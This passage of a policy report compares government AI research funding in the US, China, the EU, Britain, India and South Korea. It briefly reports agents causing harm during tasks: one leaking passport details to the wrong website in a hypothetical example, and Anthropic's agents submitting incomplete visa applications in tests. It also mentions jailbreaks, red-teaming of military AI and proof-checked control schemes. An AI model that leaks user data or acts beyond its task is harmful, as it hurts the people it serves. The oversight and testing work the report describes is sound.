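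A computing credit with a list price of $100 may cost a company much less to provide, particularly if its chips would otherwise be idle. The Department of Energy (2026) had also announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners in July, so adding the two totals could count some commitments twice. Credits may also tie researchers to a company, because a laboratory that builds its experiments around one company's model may have to pay for it or rebuild its software when the credits run out.

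The department gives its researchers access to company models, so Genesis depends on general-purpose models that companies have already paid to develop. Public money goes mainly to scientific uses, data and specialised models. One of the largest specialised projects is a $1.8 billion effort by the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and the research organisation Biohub to build virtual models of cells. According to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push*, the project should improve predictions of how diseases develop and how patients respond to treatment.

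Genesis therefore funds both specialised and general AI, but officials have not published a breakdown, and one would be hard to produce. If a team uses a general-purpose model to write the code for a specialised model of a reactor, for example, the same researcher's salary covers work on both.

### The planned cuts to other research

Genesis is growing while the administration tries to reduce federal research as a whole. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the $5 billion will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. Those agencies might therefore have spent at least part of it on something else.

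The proposed cut to NSF is almost as large as the entire Genesis commitment. FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) reports that the president requested $4 billion for NSF in 2027, down from about $8.75 billion in 2026, a cut of about $4.75 billion. But Congress decides the budget, and it largely rejected similar cuts for 2026.

In the request, the administration seeks more applied AI research at the defence and energy departments but would cut NSF's basic AI research by 32 per cent, according to Scientific American. This is hard to reconcile with the White House (2025) memo instructing agencies on research priorities for 2027, which included "fundamental research into novel AI paradigms", meaning new approaches to AI. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think general AI needs such approaches.

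*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that private capital cannot replace public investment in science, especially basic research. The economic test supports this claim for research with no foreseeable product, but much less for large language models.

The administration also plans to move part of the federal research budget of about $200 billion a year from universities to individual scientists and new research organisations, according to *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* (Chow, 2026). So far Genesis has done this only to a limited extent, since universities lead 60 per cent of its first projects.

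Mother Jones criticised the administration for celebrating company pledges while cutting research on subjects such as chronic disease. Finding the causes of chronic disease is also the first challenge on the White House's Genesis list. AI can look for patterns in health records, but researchers still have to follow patients and collect samples. If cuts end those studies, the models will have less data to learn from.

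### NSF, DARPA and the research plan

The US National Science Foundation says it invests over $700 million a year in AI. The total covers basic research on AI, the use of AI in other sciences, and studies of its effects on the economy and society. The agency also supports a group of national AI research institutes and a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The total does not show how much goes to developing new methods and how much to applying existing ones.

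One NSF award pays directly for general-purpose models. In August 2025 the agency committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project led by Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The laboratory will build open models for scientists and publish the data and code behind them. Leading companies build more capable models but usually keep their data and code secret, so the project can provide something they don't. NSF's contribution is small, at about a hundredth of one per cent of what four companies planned to invest in 2026.

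DARPA works on making AI reliable as well as on applying it. Its AI Quantified programme looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do. Another programme, SABER, is building a team and tools to find weaknesses in military AI systems by attacking them. Both programmes address the "ilities" that worried JASON and could help with general-purpose models as well as specialised ones.

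DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, combined specialised and general AI. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. The systems used general-purpose language models alongside older programs that test software by running it on unusual inputs. Much of their ability came from the language models, which companies had built for general use. As in the driverless-vehicle contests, DARPA let the teams choose their methods. In the final, the systems found about three-quarters of the flaws the organisers had planted.

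The United States also lacks an up-to-date national plan for AI research. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration referred to a forthcoming successor to the strategic plan that Obama's officials wrote in 2016 and later administrations revised. The White House's list of releases from its science office between May and October 2026 includes no such plan, though the office could have published one elsewhere. The yearly budget memo is therefore the closest thing to guidance on how agencies should divide the money, and it contains no amounts.

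### Federal testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and half of what Prometheus, the Genesis project on nuclear reactors, will receive in an average year.

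In April the centre's new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and there has been no permanent head since. The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress asked why. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence its findings, while others hope it will gain prominence and perhaps money.

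The centre's work is also getting harder as companies move from chatbots to agents. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers who check only whether it booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake along the way, such as sending the customer's passport details to the wrong website. Testers therefore have to examine every step, which takes much longer than marking a chatbot's answer. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

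Independent evaluators can do some of this work, but they depend on the companies for access. If a public centre publishes nothing, outsiders have little to check the companies' claims against.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and critical infrastructure providers. Its vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and the federal personnel office.

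Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force must report to the president within 120 days on subjects that include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The report is therefore due by 12 February 2027, shortly after the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee has to report to Congress.

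At that first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could include the long-term control problem that Obama's officials wanted researchers to study. The Force's members did not discuss new laws or rules.

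The Force has concentrated on incidents. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Clayton said companies were responsible for what their agents did. The Force is considering making reporting compulsory, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is building a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

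The Force met again on 12 November. Michael reported progress on national standards for reporting incidents, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences.

This work counts as watching, with some preparation for making AI safe. Prompt reports would fix part of the weakness that the attack on Hugging Face exposed, but a company can't report an incident it has not noticed. CNA adds that companies disclosed some of this year's other incidents only after independent researchers had found them. A reporting system therefore works better alongside a strong testing centre, which the government does not currently have.

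Democrats have questioned whether the Force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. The Force's creation is weak evidence of research priorities, because its reported work so far has concerned incidents and recommendations rather than grants.

### China

China's best-known national programme also focuses on applying AI. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued the "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The policy aims for AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In October 2025 the Communist Party proposed carrying out AI Plus in full as part of the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

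Jeffrey Ding would call this a diffusion policy. The percentages are less informative than they look, because a factory could buy an AI agent and hardly use it, and local officials under pressure to meet a target may count systems that do very little.

China also supports research on general AI. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu doubts that language models trained on huge amounts of text will lead to general intelligence. He wants machines that learn from little data, understand cause and effect, and act on values of their own. His team has tried out these ideas with Tong Tong, a virtual child that explores a simulated home.

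The institute's work is closer to what JASON called the field of AGI than to that of most leading Chinese or American companies. It may fail as earlier cognitive architectures did, but it gives China some protection if scaling up language models stops working. An American official who looked only at AI Plus would miss it. No public total for Chinese government AI research is comparable with the American one, because ministries, provinces, cities and state investment funds all contribute.

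### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, set out to mobilise about €1 billion for the use of AI in fields such as health, energy, manufacturing and public administration. It encouraged organisations to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve. The strategy also includes a Frontier AI Initiative to bring together Europe's leading developers, so it provides some support for building advanced models as well as for using AI.

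In February 2025 the Commission proposed a larger investment in computing, a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The money is to come from public and private sources. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the partnership to a CERN for AI, though it would share computers rather than create one joint laboratory. Companies could use the computers to train general-purpose or specialised models, so the budget does not indicate which kind Europe will get.

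Britain stands out for its work on safety. Its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models for dangerous abilities and pays for research on how to control them. The Associated Press comparison implies that the institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times what the United States spends on its main testing body, even though Britain's AI companies are much smaller.

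Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky research somewhat as DARPA does, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. The plan was to use advanced AI to help build a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid. People would state what must never happen, such as a power line carrying more than its safe load. An AI system would then have to prove that its proposed action kept within those limits, and a simpler program would check the proof before anyone carried out the action.

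The attraction is that people would need to trust only the checker and the mathematical model, not the powerful AI. The model is the difficult part, because some systems are harder to describe in equations than others (a hospital is harder than an electricity grid), and a correct proof about a mistaken model could still lead to an accident.

Britain also funds applications of AI, with separate programmes for science and public services. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the government adopted a target of expanding public computing for AI research twentyfold by 2030. Britain's safety work is unusually large by international standards but still a small part of its AI spending.

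### India and South Korea

India's government has come closest to stating a preference for specialised AI. Its Economic Survey of January 2026 favoured small models for particular applications over trying to match the largest American and Chinese systems. Small models need fewer chips and less electricity, and India has many local problems and languages that foreign companies may neglect.

But the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, divides its money differently. It has ₹103.7 billion, or about $1.25 billion, for five years:

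| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Computing | 44% |
| Centre for developing India's own models | 19% |
| Money for start-ups | 19% |
| Skills | 9% |
| Developing applications | 7% |
| Datasets | 2% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 0.2% |

The government has chosen companies such as Sarvam AI to build large language models for India's languages, so the mission pays for general-purpose models despite the economists' advice. The two positions may be compatible, because a country can train one broad model in its own languages and then adapt it cheaply to farming or health, as the finance ministry would adapt a model for its letters. The safety figure is harder to defend, although some safety work may appear under other headings.

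South Korea has funded both general-purpose models and general AI more openly. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by companies such as LG and SK Telecom, to develop national models. The government supplies chips and data and eliminates teams after regular evaluations. It wanted the winners to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models. Funding several teams with different methods is less risky than choosing a single design, as Japan did in 1982, but a target based on foreign models encourages the teams to follow those models rather than try something new.

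In early 2025, the science ministry also proposed a programme on the core technology of general AI, worth about 1 trillion won (some $700 million). Few other democracies have proposed so explicitly to build general AI in the ordinary sense. The programme is still small compared with the government's proposed AI budget for 2026, which was 10.1 trillion won, three times the 2025 figure. Of the 10.1 trillion, 2.6 trillion was for using AI in industry, daily life and public services, and 7.5 trillion was for skilled people and infrastructure.

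### The programmes compared

The sums in the table cover different periods, and some include private money or donated computing, so they cannot be used to rank the countries. Budgets are not detailed enough to show the split between specialised and general-purpose AI in the Genesis Mission, at NSF, or in any programme that mainly buys chips. They also do not separately list safety research funded within larger grants.

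| Country | Main programme | Money | Kind of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion from agencies, plus company pledges of $2.4 billion in credits and tools | Applying |
| United States | NSF's AI research | Over $700 million a year | Basic research and applying; split unclear |
| United States | Federal testing centre | $10 million a year | Watching |
| China | AI Plus | No comparable total | Applying |
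| China | Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | No comparable total | Building |
| European Union | Apply AI | About €1 billion | Mainly applying |
| European Union | AI gigafactories | €20 billion planned, public and private | Too coarse to tell |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Roughly $80 million a year | Watching and making safe |
| Britain | Safeguarded AI | £59 million at launch | Making safe |
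| India | IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years | Applying and general-purpose models; computing too coarse to tell |
| South Korea | National AI budget | 10.1 trillion won proposed for 2026 | Applying; infrastructure too coarse to tell |
| South Korea | General-AI research | About 1 trillion won proposed | Building |
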